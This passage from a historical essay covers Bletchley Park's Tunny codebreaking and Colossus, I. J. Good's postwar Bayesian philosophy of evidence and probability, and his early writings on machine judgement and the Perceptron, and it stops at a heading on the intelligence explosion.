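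The lower figure is easy to check in decibans. In a message of 1,080 characters, a score four standard deviations above chance is 606 zeros. With a 55 per cent bias, each 0 has a Bayes factor of 0.55/0.5 and adds 0.414 decibans, while each 1 subtracts 0.458. The 606 zeros and 474 ones total +34 decibans. The prior odds of 1 to 1,270 are −31 decibans, which leaves +3, or about 2 to 1 on. The lack of a close rival also counts in the setting's favour. Zabell simulated the problem a thousand times and found average odds of 2.97 to 1.

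The figure of 23 to 1 is wrong for two reasons. First, it is based on the assumption that the right setting would certainly score at least 606, which would happen only about a quarter of the time. Allowing for that cuts the odds to about 6 to 1. Second, the calculation treats a score of exactly 606 as "606 or more", which is stronger evidence than the exact score. Using the exact score lowers the odds to 2 to 1.

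The odds implied by a score of four standard deviations also depended on the length of the message. Zabell got average odds of 2 to 1 against for a message of 500 characters and 28 to 1 on for one of 2,542, because the same lead in standard deviations is a lead of more characters in a longer message. A codebreaker who believed in odds of 23 to 1 could spend a long time on a message's remaining wheels while other messages waited, when there was one chance in four that the first two wheels were wrong.

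Good and colleagues dated these mistakes to before the deciban arrived from Hut 8. Zabell credits Good with bringing it, which is likely, since Good seems to have been the first of Newman's codebreakers to come from Hut 8.

The Newmanry also had a formula for human error. If a test has a Bayes factor of *f* when someone does it correctly, and tells us nothing when they don't, and if the probability that they did it correctly is *p*, then the factor to use is

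*pf* + 1 − *p*

Suppose a low score appears to count against a setting by a factor of 1,000, or 30 decibans, but there is a one in ten chance that somebody made a mistake with the tape. The factor is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101, or only 10 decibans against. With that chance of a mistake, even a lower score can't count for more than 10 decibans. One missing letter on a tape made a run worthless, and the section spent about half of its working time on checking.

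### What Colossus did and what people did

Newman thought electronic counters could do the counting fast enough to be useful, and in December 1942 he got the job of developing the machines. The first, Heath Robinson, started work in June 1943. It read two loops of paper tape, one with the message and the other with the wheel patterns, and compared them in every relative position. The tapes stretched and tore, operators made mistakes, and in the first three months the section never set more than three messages in a week.

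Colossus needed only the message tape because Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, designed it to generate the wheel patterns electronically. The first machine had 1,500 valves, and Spartacus Educational's *Max Newman* quotes Good's recollection that this was one reason many people did not expect it to work. Good and colleagues wrote in 1945 that it arrived in February 1944, though *Colossus Origins and Originators* (2004) puts its installation in December 1943. The machine more than doubled the section's output at once.

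Colossus read 5,000 characters a second. Testing 1,271 settings on a message of 10,000 characters took 1,271 turns of the tape at two seconds each, or 42 minutes. Machines with five counters could test five settings on each turn, which cut the time to less than nine minutes. Heath Robinson, at 2,000 characters a second, would have needed an hour and three-quarters.

Priestley and Haigh (2019), in *Colossus*, set out to write the manual the machine had never had, and concluded that it was not programmable. It took in streams of digits and put out counts. Operators could use its plugs and switches to choose which digits it combined and counted, but they could not usefully have given it a different kind of work without considerable changes to the hardware. Good, in later life, had described Colossus as "programmed largely by plugboards", and people often call it the first programmable electronic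 computer.

People had to choose which channels to combine and which wheels to try first. They also set the minimum score that Colossus would print, read the printed scores, and decided whether to continue with the message or give it up. Most of the operators were Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, who also prepared tapes and did calculations. By May 1945 the section had ten Colossi, 26 codebreakers, 28 engineers and 273 Wrens. In the last week of March it found the chi settings of 358 messages.

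The division of labour depended partly on how many machines there were. At first the Newmanry tried to set all twelve wheels by machine. After some months it realised that people who knew German could find the psi and motor settings by hand once the chi digits had been removed, and it passed that work to the Testery. When Colossi became plentiful at the end of 1944, the Newmanry again did much of this work by machine.

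### Finding the wheel patterns

All of this required the codebreakers to know the wheel patterns already. At first they could often get these from two messages enciphered with the same key, but German precautions made such pairs rare. Then, in July 1944, the Germans began to change the patterns every day instead of every month. There were about 10⁴⁵ possible sets of chi patterns, or 10³⁸ that fit the rules the Germans followed in making them.

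Tutte had suggested a way to work out the wheel patterns from a single long message. The codebreaker drew a rectangle with 41 positions along one side for the first chi wheel and 31 along the other for the second. For each character of the message, he recorded the two-channel sum in the cell for the positions that the two wheels had reached, counting from an arbitrary start. Each cell's final entry was the number of zeros minus the number of ones. Because the stream under the chi digits had more zeros than ones, a positive entry suggested that the two wheels had the same digit at those positions, and a negative entry suggested different digits. Strictly, the digits compared were the differences between successive digits on each wheel. A message of 4,000 characters, roughly the shortest that would do, put only about three digits in each cell, so many of the signs were wrong.

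Zabell gives a small simulated example, with wheels of three and five positions:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −10 | −2 | +6 | −2 | +12 |
| Row 2 | −2 | −4 | −16 | +4 | −22 |
| Row 3 | −8 | −14 | +4 | +4 | +12 |

Three of the fifteen signs are wrong. But rows 1 and 3 are alike, and row 2 is more or less their opposite, so a reasonable first guess for the shorter wheel is 0, 1, 0. To allow for the 1, we reverse the signs in row 2. The columns then add up to −16, −12, +26, −2 and +46. A negative total means a 1 and a positive total means a 0, so the longer wheel is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the pattern that Zabell used to generate the numbers. (Swapping all the 0s and 1s on both wheels would produce the same rectangle, so the method leaves that choice open.)

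With a real rectangle, the codebreaker used the new pattern for one wheel to correct the pattern for the other, and went back and forth until neither changed. The process always settled on some pattern, but after a poor first guess it could be the wrong one.

Flowers had designed Colossus to find settings, but in 1944 the Newmanry, whose most experienced codebreakers included Good and Michie, began using it to find patterns too. At first they set up a provisional pattern on the machine, changed one digit and ran the count again. They kept the change if the score went up and otherwise put the digit back. Some later Colossi had a special panel for this work, which eventually occupied three machines and about 18 Wrens on each shift. Some could also produce the rectangle, but this was slightly disappointing because people still had to copy it onto squared paper.

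### The General Report and later memories

In the *General Report*'s chapter on probability, Good and colleagues defined probability as the degree of belief that one ought to have, given certain evidence. They imagined drawing a coin from a barrel of 10,000 ordinary pennies and one double-headed one, then tossing it twenty times and getting twenty heads. The prior odds that the coin is double-headed are −40 decibans, and each head adds 3, or about 60 altogether. The total is 20 decibans, or odds of 100 to 1 that it is the double-headed coin. They compared this to finding a needle in a haystack, where an object needs a large factor in its favour because there is so much hay. They also complained of a "prominent school of Statisticians who do not even accept Bayes' theorem", which was a little unfair, since the dispute was about where to apply it.

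The chapter also supports Good's story that he connected Turing's method with Bayes' theorem. Good was one of its three authors, so this is not independent confirmation, but it shows that the story was not a late invention.

According to the AlanTuring.net page *The general report on Tunny*, the report remained classified until the middle of 2000. Good had let slip a hint about the machine thirty years earlier. Ward (2013), in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*, tells how the historian Brian Randell, looking into Turing's war work, came across a mention of something "classified" in a paper that Good had published in 1970. (Ward wrongly calls Good one of the engineers.)

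None of the report's chapters is about thinking machines. The closest passage from 1945 describes watching Colossus at work, and mentions "the uncanny action of the typewriter" as it printed the right scores "without and beyond human aid". The modern editors suspect that Michie, who wrote poetry, helped write it. The passage describes the novelty of seeing a machine work by itself, but does not claim that the machine was intelligent.

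The evidence that Good talked with Turing and Michie during the war about machines that might learn or play chess comes from decades-old memories. It fits what Good and Michie did later. Michie designed a matchbox device that could learn noughts and crosses, and Shiu quotes Good on his work towards a chess program in the 1960s. But their memories were not always reliable, even about Tunny. In 2002 they maintained that it would have been a better cipher without its motor wheels, and Michie thought nobody would then have broken it. Zabell finds this hard to justify, since American codebreakers had easily solved a similar machine in the 1930s. Good and Michie probably did talk about thinking machines at Bletchley, but their later accounts of who said what deserve some caution.

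## Good's Bayesian philosophy after the war

After 1945 Good turned the scoring method he had learned from Turing into a general philosophy of probability, though he could not reveal that it had been used to break ciphers. He drafted *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1946 and finished it in 1948. The book (Good, 1950) offered one theory of probability for science, statistics and everyday reasoning. Most of his later positions develop ideas from it.

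### A theory of consistent belief

Good started with comparisons between beliefs. You may believe more strongly that it will rain tomorrow than that the roof will fall in, even if you can't put a number on either. The book uses "you" as a technical term for whoever is doing the believing. For Good, a theory of probability was a fixed method of deriving new comparisons from the ones you already hold. If a new comparison contradicts an old one, you have to reconsider and drop something. Good called your beliefs "reasonable" if no contradiction turns up.

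On this view probability is like logic, which can show that three of your opinions can't all be true but not which to give up. Jeffreys had gone further, holding that a given body of evidence supports a hypothesis to one particular degree, whoever is judging it. Good doubted that anyone could construct such a theory for general use. He pointed out that a juryman may put the probability of guilt above 0.99 without being able to trace the source of his opinion.

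### What Good could not say

Readers in 1950 could not have known where much of this came from. Good appeared on the title page as a "former lecturer" at Manchester, although he had by then been at GCHQ for about two years. He thanked Turing, Newman and Michie for reading the draft but did not say how the four knew one another. He credited Turing with the technical use of the word "factor" and with measuring its logarithm in units borrowed from acoustics, so Hut 8's decibans appeared in the book as decibels. He dated Turing's suggestion to a conversation in 1940, probably by mistake, since he started at Bletchley a year later.

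Other traces of the wartime work are easy to spot now. One example has ten fair dice and a loaded one in a hat, much like the barrel of pennies in the secret report on Tunny. One exercise is to prove that adding several random digits and keeping only the last digit of the total reduces any bias in them. The same happened when the Germans added streams of 0s and 1s, though the result would also have been useful to anyone who needed random numbers.

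Secrecy also affected who got the credit. Good credited Wald with sequential testing and could not add that Hut 8 had been using a similar method by 1941. *Expected weight of evidence*, the average that Turing had used to predict how well Banburismus would work, is now usually called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, after two American codebreakers who published on it in 1951. Solomon Kullback had spent three months at Bletchley, according to Shiu, and Good told Banks that an unpublished paper of his own had prompted Kullback's work. *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* notes, beside a 1946 paper on recurring decimals, that Good had solved this "teleprinter problem" in 1941 but did not submit it then. He gave no reason, but the nickname suggests that it was wartime secrecy.

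The book almost went unpublished. Cambridge University Press rejected it, possibly on Jeffreys's advice, since a colleague had seen the manuscript on Jeffreys's desk. Good then did nothing with it for months. When Michie urged him to try another publisher, Good objected that he was in London and the manuscript was in Manchester, and Michie told him to take a train.

Shiu quotes two reviewers of Good's book. One thought that "statisticians in general will not accept Dr Good's approach", while the other found the book interesting whether or not one agreed with it. Fisher, who opposed Bayesian methods, also told Good that he found it interesting. L. J. Savage, an American statistician who was writing his own Bayesian book, visited Good in London in 1951 or 1952 because he knew of Good's. Shiu counts more than 1,500 citations of it.

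Good might have found it easier to defend Bayesian methods if he could have described the codebreaking. Critics doubted that the methods were practical, and the best examples were classified. Edward Simpson, later a well-known statistician, had used Bayes' theorem at Bletchley on a Japanese naval code, without knowing that Turing's section was using it too. So a few people in the profession knew privately that the methods had worked. Shiu leaves open whether this changed anyone's mind. Critics could still have objected that codebreakers had unusually good priors.

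### Why weight of evidence is a logarithm

Hut 8's weight of evidence, the logarithm of the Bayes factor, is also the change in the logarithm of the odds:

W(H : E) = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] = log O(H | E) − log O(H)

where O(H) is the odds of H beforehand and O(H | E) the odds afterwards. Good called the logarithm of the odds the *plausibility* of H, a name the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had suggested after reading a draft of the chapter. The weight of evidence is then the plausibility gained.

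Good told Banks that for a Bayesian the logarithm of the Bayes factor was "the only possible definition" of the weight of evidence. The argument assumes that the weight of a piece of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis H is true and how probable it is if H is false. It also assumes that your final probability depends only on that weight and your prior, and that more weight always means a higher final probability. For any given prior, a larger Bayes factor gives a higher final probability, so weight must increase with the factor. If we also want the weights of independent pieces of evidence to add up while their factors multiply, weight must be the logarithm of the factor. The base of the logarithm sets the unit.

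Weight of evidence assigns 10 decibans to any evidence that multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 10, whatever its starting probability. An obvious alternative is to measure evidence by how much it raises the probability, but that amount depends on the starting point. Multiplying the odds by 10 takes a probability of 0.5 to 0.91, a gain of 0.41, but takes 0.001 only to 0.0099, a gain of less than 0.01, even though the evidence is equally strong in both cases.

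### Probabilities known only within limits

Good rarely expected anyone to know a probability exactly. A typical judgement in his system is that a probability lies between ½ and ¾. You could reach this range by judging an event more likely than drawing a red card from a pack, but less likely than drawing a card that isn't a heart.

To estimate very small probabilities, Good used what he called the *device of imaginary results*. Suppose you want a prior probability that a man is telepathic, and you imagine him guessing 20 random digits correctly. If this would make you think him more likely telepathic than not, your prior must be above about 10⁻²⁰, because each correct digit multiplies the odds by 10. If three correct digits would leave you doubtful, your prior is below about 10⁻³. So your prior lies in the very wide range between about −200 and −30 decibans.

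Good imagined a man guessing the results of 1,000 coin spins, and supposed that a telepath would be right three times in four. Each correct guess then adds 1.76 decibans to the evidence for telepathy, and each wrong one subtracts 3.01. In Good's example, the man guessed 497 spins correctly. The table adds two better scores.

| Correct guesses | Weight of evidence | Final plausibility from the lowest prior | Final plausibility from the highest prior |
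|---|---|---|---|
| 497 | −639 | −839 | −669 |
| 650 | +91 | −109 | +61 |
| 700 | +330 | +130 | +300 |

With 497 or 700 correct guesses, the prior makes no practical difference. With 650, a person at one end of the range would be almost sure that the man was telepathic, and a person at the other would be almost sure that he wasn't. (Either might prefer to conclude that he was cheating. Good's example required the experimenter to have ruled that out, or else to count cheating as part of the hypothesis.)

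### Where the priors come from

Frequentists worried about results like the one with 650 correct guesses. Two people accept the same data and do the arithmetic correctly, yet end up certain of opposite things because they began with prior probabilities that neither can justify. A frequentist test avoids this because its false alarm rate, say one in twenty, doesn't depend on what anybody believed beforehand.

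Good replied that a vague prior makes Bayes' theorem less effective but doesn't prevent its use. He thought it "hardly satisfactory" to say that a probability exists only when you can estimate it closely. He also argued that his opponents relied on judgement too, since he considered Wald's choice of tolerable error rates "just as subjective" as a prior. A scientist who doesn't state his prior gains only a superficial objectivity, and his readers may think the hypothesis more probable than he does.

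Good was right that nobody avoids judgement, but his comparison with Wald goes too far. When you choose an error rate, you decide how much risk to accept, and the rate then holds whatever the truth is, provided the model behind the test is right. A prior, however, is an opinion about the world and can be mistaken. Good has a stronger case that you can't choose a sensible error rate without some idea of the prior. One false alarm in twenty is far too many when, as with the Tunny settings, there are more than a thousand wrong answers for each right one. D'Agostini, a present-day Bayesian, advises people who say they cannot state priors to stay away from probabilistic inference.

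Good's other response was to put probabilities on the prior itself. Suppose that ten draws from an urn have produced seven red balls, three blue and no green. Adding a constant *k* to every count avoids an estimate of zero for green and gives the next draw a probability of *k*/(10 + 3*k*) of being green. That is 0.08 with *k* = 1 and 0.01 with *k* = 0.1, so the estimate depends heavily on *k*. The Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson had derived a rule of this form. Good saw that the counts contain information about *k*, since very uneven counts favour a small value, so he spread his probability over many values of *k* and used Bayes' theorem to update it from the counts. He conceded that judgements become vaguer at each higher level of prior, but thought that the vagueness also matters less there. Bayesians now call such a model *hierarchical*.

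### The chance of something new

A naturalist trapping moths can't add a constant to the count of every species in the forest, because she doesn't know how many species there are or what they all are. Turing had faced the same problem at Bletchley with the three-letter groups that German operators picked from a book. Good published the solution in 1953 as a paper about species and words. He credited Turing with the basic formula but could not mention the ciphers.

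Suppose we have N observations, and let *n*ᵣ be the number of kinds seen exactly *r* times. Take one observation out and pretend that it has not happened yet. Would it have been something new? It would if its kind appears nowhere else in the sample, which means that we saw that kind exactly once. There are *n*₁ such observations among the N. If the next observation is like the ones we already have, the chance that it will be of an unseen kind is therefore about

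*n*₁ / N

The same step works for kinds we have already seen. An observation that we take out belongs to a kind with *r* other appearances if that kind has *r* + 1 appearances altogether. There are *n*ᵣ₊₁ such kinds, each with *r* + 1 observations, so the chance that the next observation belongs to some kind seen *r* times is about (*r* + 1)*n*ᵣ₊₁ / N. We share this equally among the *n*ᵣ kinds. Each gets the probability it would have had if we had seen it

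*r*\* = (*r* + 1) *n*ᵣ₊₁ / *n*ᵣ

times instead of *r*.

Say the naturalist has caught 100 moths, including 20 species she has seen once and 8 she has seen twice. The chance that the next moth is of a new species is 20/100, or 0.20. A species seen once gets an adjusted count of 2 × 8/20 = 0.8, so its probability is 0.008 instead of 0.01. Together, the 20 species seen once get a probability of 0.16 instead of the 0.20 that simple proportions would give them. That frees 0.04 of the 0.20 needed for unseen species, and the other 0.16 comes from species she has caught more than once.

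Pretending to take one observation out gives an estimate that is right on average for a sample of N − 1 observations, rather than the full N. If a kind has true probability *p*, the chance of seeing it exactly once in N observations is N*p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by N gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹, which is exactly the average probability of meeting something new after N − 1 observations.

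For large *r* the formula is unreliable. If she has caught one species exactly nine times and none exactly ten times, that species gets an adjusted count of zero, which is absurd. In his paper, Good dealt with this by smoothing the numbers *n*ᵣ before using them. He told Banks that dictionary-makers ought to know about the work, because it shows how large a vocabulary you need to cover, say, 98 per cent of running text. If 200 of the words in a 10,000-word sample occur only once, the words in the sample should cover about 98 per cent of similar text.

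The usual complaint about priors is much weaker here, because the sample itself shows how common rare kinds are. Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes*. It still assumes that the next observation will be like the earlier ones, an assumption that fails if the naturalist moves her trap to another forest.

### Why free evidence is worth having

In November 1954 Good and Fisher were discussants at a lecture on ethics and decisions by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Good objected that any method meant to avoid personal judgement has to discard information, and added that this was true even of Fisher's work. An experimenter who assigns treatments at random, for instance, has to ignore the particular arrangement that chance produced. Good meant the remark about Fisher largely as a compliment. Fisher was white-faced when he rose to answer, and that evening he called Good an upstart.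 When Good wrote to explain himself, Fisher replied that he had suspected the organisers of wanting a dog fight.

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should judge a hypothesis on all the evidence we have rather than on part of it. If a probability is a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, then the probability of the hypothesis on half the evidence is as correct as its probability on all of it. In a three-page paper of 1967, Good answered that we should expect to make better decisions with more evidence, as long as getting it takes no money or effort.

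Let U(*a*) be the expected utility of an act *a*, meaning the value of its possible results averaged according to their probabilities, and let U(*a* | *e*) be its expected utility once you know that a test has given the result *e*. Then

Σ P(*e*) maxₐ U(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(*e*) U(*a* | *e*) = maxₐ U(*a*)

The left side is the average when you see the result before choosing an act, and the right side is the average when you choose one act in advance and stick to it. For any result, the best act is at least as good as the one chosen in advance, so the left side can't be lower. It is higher if some possible result would make a different act better.

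The codebreaker with ten possible settings shows how large the gain can be. The setting she has picked has a probability of 0.1 of being right. Going ahead with it gains 4 units if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, so her expectation is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, and she does better to drop it and get 0. She can instead test the setting first. As before, a right setting passes 60 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent, so hers has a probability of 0.15 of passing. A pass raises the probability that it is right to 0.4, and going ahead is then worth 1.6 − 0.6 = +1. If the setting fails, she drops it and gets 0. The test therefore raises her expectation from 0 to 0.15 × 1 = 0.15.

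The theorem is about what she should expect given her own knowledge, so she may still end up worse off. A colleague who already knew that her setting was wrong would expect her to lose 0.1 units by running the test, since one time in ten it would lead her to go ahead. Good titled a 1974 follow-up paper "A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous".

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, had already proved much the same result in a note he never published, and the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had anticipated Good's argument in 1931.

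### The cost of thinking

The test is worth having at a price of 0.1 units but not at 0.2. Thinking and calculating also use resources, and Good thought a rational person should take this into account when maximizing expected utility. He called this *type II rationality*. Type I rationality is the textbook ideal, which assumes that thinking uses no resources.

Good had worked this way at Bletchley, long before he had a name for it, when he rounded Hut 8's scores to half-decibans. For work with Colossus, he suggested adding up the sizes of deviations instead of their squares because it was quicker. In the 1950 book, he allowed people to use a simplified version of their beliefs if they judged that the full version would give nearly the same answer. He called this "slightly dishonest", then described it more leniently as a very deep judgement.

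Under type II rationality, you may need another calculation to find out whether a calculation is worth doing, and you would then have to ask whether that one is worth doing. At some point you have to stop and use your judgement, so type II rationality can't be a complete set of instructions.

It was also Good's reason for keeping frequentist methods. He told Banks that he thought of them mostly as a collection of techniques rather than a philosophy, and he called his own position a "Bayes/non-Bayes compromise". In 1950 he raised the case of a coin that comes up heads 540 times in 1,000 spins. A fair coin strays at least that far from 500 about one time in 80. This probability is quick to calculate and suggests that the coin deserves a closer look, but it does not mean the odds are 80 to 1 that the coin is biased. The Bayes factor for bias depends on how large a bias you expect. If every chance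 of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely for a biased coin, the factor is about 1, and the 540 heads are no evidence of bias. If the chance must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the factor is about 7. The largest possible factor is 25, which comes from assuming that the chance is exactly 0.54.

You can also apply the compromise in reverse, by calculating a Bayes factor from a rough prior and then asking, as a frequentist would, how often a fair coin would produce one at least as large. A poor prior may make this a weak test, but it won't increase the rate of false alarms.

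James Berger, a leading Bayesian of the next generation, reviewed *Good Thinking*, Good's 1983 collection of papers. He wrote that he was "in greatest accord with Good" on the balance between idealism and pragmatism. The remark comes from *Extracts from reviews of Good Thinking*, a selection of praise.

In a short piece of 1971, Good listed eleven questions on which Bayesians differ, such as whether probabilities are sharp or known only within limits, whether physical probabilities exist, and whether one should allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. Four questions had two possible answers, six had three and one had four. Multiplying the numbers of answers gives 46,656 kinds of Bayesian, which was more than the number of professional statisticians, so some kinds had no members. Though the count was a joke, the distinctions matter when judging objections to Bayesianism. An objection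 to people who claim to know exact priors, for example, doesn't apply to someone who claims only a range.

### Probabilities that change by thought alone

If you have never looked up the hundredth decimal digit of π, 1 in 10 seems the right probability that it is a 9, and you would be foolish to bet at much worse odds. But the digit follows from the definition of π, and a theorem in Good's own book gives probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what you are assuming. Your probability should therefore have been 1 or 0 from the start. Calculating the digit shows that it is a 9, which raises your probability from 0.1 to nearly 1 even though you have observed nothing new about the world.

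Good called a probability of this kind *evolving* in 1968 and later *dynamic*. His favourite illustration was chess, where both players can see the whole position and are uncertain only because they can't work everything out. Suppose White is considering a sacrifice and gives it a 0.3 probability of winning by force. Black has ten replies. If the sacrifice fails, exactly one of them refutes it, but White doesn't know which. She works through six replies and finds no refutation. This was certain to happen if the sacrifice wins and had a probability of 0.4 if it doesn't, so the Bayes factor is 2.5, and her probability rises to 0.52. After nine replies without a refutation it is 0.81, although no piece has moved.

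Her available time has changed, though, and type II rationality takes that into account. Whether she should examine the tenth reply depends on how much time she has left and what else she could do with it.

Good applied the same thinking to pure mathematics. The Mertens conjecture concerns a running total in which each whole number counts as +1, −1 or 0 according to its prime factors. If the conjecture is true, the total never gets further from zero than the square root of the last number counted. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the total should eventually break this limit, but only slowly. The conjecture would then be false, but the total would still be consistent with the Riemann hypothesis, which sets a looser limit. In the 1960s Good and his former GCHQ colleague Bob Churchhouse gathered computer evidence that the signs do behave this way. As Shiu recounts, other mathematicians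 already suspected that the conjecture was false, and in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it.

Mathematicians clearly have such degrees of belief, but it is harder to say what rules these beliefs should follow. The ordinary axioms of probability assume that you have already seen every logical consequence of what you know, which you haven't. White's calculation treats her analysis of each reply as if it were an experiment. This is a convenient approximation that works well enough in a simple example, but it is not a theory.

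Dynamic probability and type II rationality matter only to a reasoner with limited time. One with unlimited time would know every digit of π and the best move in every chess position, and would never need to round a score. A chess program with three minutes for a move is in much the same situation as a person with three minutes, so both ideas apply to machines unchanged. Good–Turing estimation and the theorem about free evidence also apply to machines, because they deal with ignorance of the world, which even unlimited calculation would not remove.

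Priors are harder to transfer to a machine, because Good's theory starts from a person's judgements and it is not obvious what a machine would use instead. Good noticed this problem in 1950. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had been trying to define probabilities from the structure of a language, so that they would follow from rules rather than judgement. Good preferred judgement for people, but remarked in passing that "something like Carnap's theory" would be needed if anyone ever built an "electronic reasoning machine". In a 1959 article, he returned to the question of how a machine might judge probabilities.

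## Good's writings on machine intelligence before 1965

Good talked with Turing about thinking machines during the war and was at Manchester while Newman's group was developing its computer, but he seems to have published little on the subject until 1959. In one of two texts from that year, he asked whether a machine could make judgements. The other, an assessment of an early artificial neural network, already contained the idea of an "explosion". In a short essay in 1962, he described the explosion step by step and guessed when it would happen.

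### Turing's warning and Good's remark of 1951

Turing published his case for thinking machines in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. He proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a woman in conversation by teleprinter. By Good's account, the machine passes if it can fool people in five minutes as well as a man could, and Turing thought this might happen within fifty years. Good thought the paper was better at answering objections than at explaining how to build such a machine. He did not know whether Turing had ever tried to work out how to organise the program. Good had known Turing since 1941, so this suggests that their talks about thinking machines never reached a design.

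In 1951 Turing asked where we would be if a machine came to "think more intelligently than we do", as quoted in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. People might keep such machines in their place by switching off the power at strategic moments, but he expected that we would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He called this a new danger that could give us anxiety.

That passage does not mention a machine that builds a cleverer machine, the step that sets Good's argument apart. Good may have taken that step in the same year. In a note to his 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he gave two earlier references for the "explosive" development he expected in science, the 1958 IBM lecture and page 107 of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, series A, for 1951. He did not quote the 1951 remark in the note or say how much of the argument it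 contained. But if it made the same point, the idea was several years older than the Perceptron, which Good later named as one of the things that provoked his 1965 paper. The Perceptron would then help to explain the kind of machine he wanted to build, but not the origin of his idea of an explosion.

### Judgements that nobody programmed

Good gave two talks in January 1958 on the question "Could a Machine Make Probability Judgments?", one to a group of philosophers of science. The American magazine Computers and Automation printed the text in two parts in 1959.

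Good's theory of probability started from a person's judgements, which made it awkward to ask whether a machine could make judgements of its own. A computer could easily work out the consequences of judgements its operator had fed in, but Good would say it had made a judgement only if the result did not follow from them. If the programmer specified exactly how to reach the result, the machine would be following a rule. The instructions therefore had to be imprecise, and it was not obvious how to give a machine imprecise instructions.

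Good's most practical answer was a chess program that learns from corrections. Such a program can work out forced sequences of captures, but it must then assess the quiet position at the end of each one. In his article, Good proposed scoring each kind of advantage, such as an extra pawn, control of the central squares or a pair of bishops. The scores would add up to the logarithm of the odds of winning rather than losing. The machine would start with random scores. A teacher would tell it whether its estimate for each position was too high or too low, and it would gradually adjust the scores until its estimates were sensible.

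Good's chess arithmetic was much the same as that used in Hut 8, where clerks added a fixed score for each run of repeated letters. Some statistics on master games suggested that White's odds of winning rather than losing were about 1.4 at the start, or 1.5 decibans. Good thought this advantage was worth a fifth of a centre pawn. A whole pawn therefore multiplies the odds by 1.4⁵, which he rounded to 5, or 7 decibans. He suggested that the probabilities of winning, drawing and losing might be *p*², 2*pq* and *q*², where *p* and *q* add up to 1. With odds of 1.4, White then wins 29 per cent of games, draws 50 per cent and loses 21 per cent. With odds of 5, White wins 48 per cent and loses 10 per cent. For a queen, which he valued at nine and a half pawns, Good got a factor of about 5 million, which is far too large for any collection of real games to confirm.

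Good thought that such a program would be making judgements "in a reasonable but rather thin sense". Anyone who did not know which scores it had settled on would not know how it was judging. In a note to the 1962 essay, he proposed a general test based on this idea, that a machine has made a judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision.

This test is flawed because it depends on what other people know. If somebody printed out the chess program's scores, the program would no longer count as making judgements, although it would play exactly as before. Good anticipated this objection in 1959 and answered that psychologists might one day find out how people make judgements too. That is a fair point, but it also counts against his test, because we would hardly say that people had stopped making judgements once a psychologist had explained how they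 do it.

Good thought that machines built largely from random networks of artificial neurons might be capable of judgement in a fuller sense. He imagined rewarding such a machine by pouring a chemical over it that would make the neurons it had just used fire more easily, and punishing it with an antidote. If the machine still behaved badly after a few fresh starts, its makers would classify it as delinquent and redesign it. He thought that within twenty years such a machine, probably combined with an ordinary computer, might make judgements that we understood little better than our own. He regarded this as a success, and did not discuss how anyone would check the machine's aims.

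### The Perceptron

IBM had a practical interest in such networks. In December 1958 Good lectured at one of its research laboratories on the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had invented, and IBM printed the lecture the following June. Good (1959) explained in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would learn to tell, for example, squares from circles without anyone programming a definition of either.

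A simple Perceptron has a grid of sensory points, each of which is on or off. Random connections run from these points to a layer of association units. Some connections excite a unit and others inhibit it. If *x* exciting connections and *y* inhibiting ones come from points that are on, the unit's output is

(*x* − *y*)*v*

where *v* is a number called the unit's value. Each association unit feeds one of the possible responses, and the response with the larger total wins. To train the machine, the experimenter reinforces the units behind the right response, which raises their values.

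Suppose there are only two association units, A for "square" and B for "circle", each with a value of 1. A unit's output is its value multiplied by *x* − *y*, the number of exciting signals it receives minus the number of inhibiting ones. A square gives A five exciting signals and two inhibiting ones, and gives B six and two. A's output is 3 and B's is 4, so the machine wrongly answers "circle". The experimenter reinforces A, raising its value to 1.5. The same square now produces 4.5 from A and 4 from B, so the machine answers correctly. A circle for which *x* − *y* is 2 at A and 5 at B still gets the right answer, because A's output is 3 and B's is 5. With many units and shapes, it is much harder to predict whether the values will settle down usefully, and Rosenblatt was trying to prove theorems about this.

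Rosenblatt was making little progress. Two people who told Good about a recent symposium reported that Rosenblatt had said his new mathematics replaced his earlier mathematics, but they said the new work was wrong too. His experiments were hard to judge because nobody had reported them properly. His machine could apparently tell whether a shape was in the left or right half of its grid, and it was rumoured to distinguish squares from circles. Good's list of Rosenblatt's contributions began with the choice of "a good name" and the publicity, which had helped to bring in a grant of $100,000. But Good thought the theorems were worth pursuing, because correct ones would save a great deal of experimenting.

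Good could see why the rumour might be true. After enough training, a new square would probably cover much the same points as some square the machine had already seen. With many association units, that overlap might be enough. He compared this to Zatocoding, a method of indexing documents on punched cards.

Suppose each card has room for 200 holes and each document has eight index terms. Every term in the index has its own set of 17 positions, picked at random. A clerk punches the positions for a document's eight terms, which fills about half the card. To find documents on a subject, she pulls out the cards with holes in all 17 positions for that term. A card for a document on another subject has roughly 1 chance in 100,000 of matching by accident. With one position for each term, the index could have only 200 terms, but with overlapping sets it can have thousands. Good thought the brain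 probably saved neurons in the same way, by using each one in a great many concepts. He developed this idea at length in the 1965 paper.

In the lecture, Good also suggested where a machine's prior probabilities might come from. He thought that the simplicity and cogency of a hypothesis should determine its initial probability, which Bayes' theorem could then revise. Without a proper measure of simplicity, people rely on a feeling of aesthetic pleasure. He therefore wanted the machine to tend to reinforce circuits that corresponded to simple hypotheses, even if its measure of simplicity was "nowhere near optimal". This links Good's statistics to his ideas about intelligent machines, but it concerns how a machine would learn, and he did not use it when he wrote about the intelligence explosion.

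### The explosion in the IBM lecture

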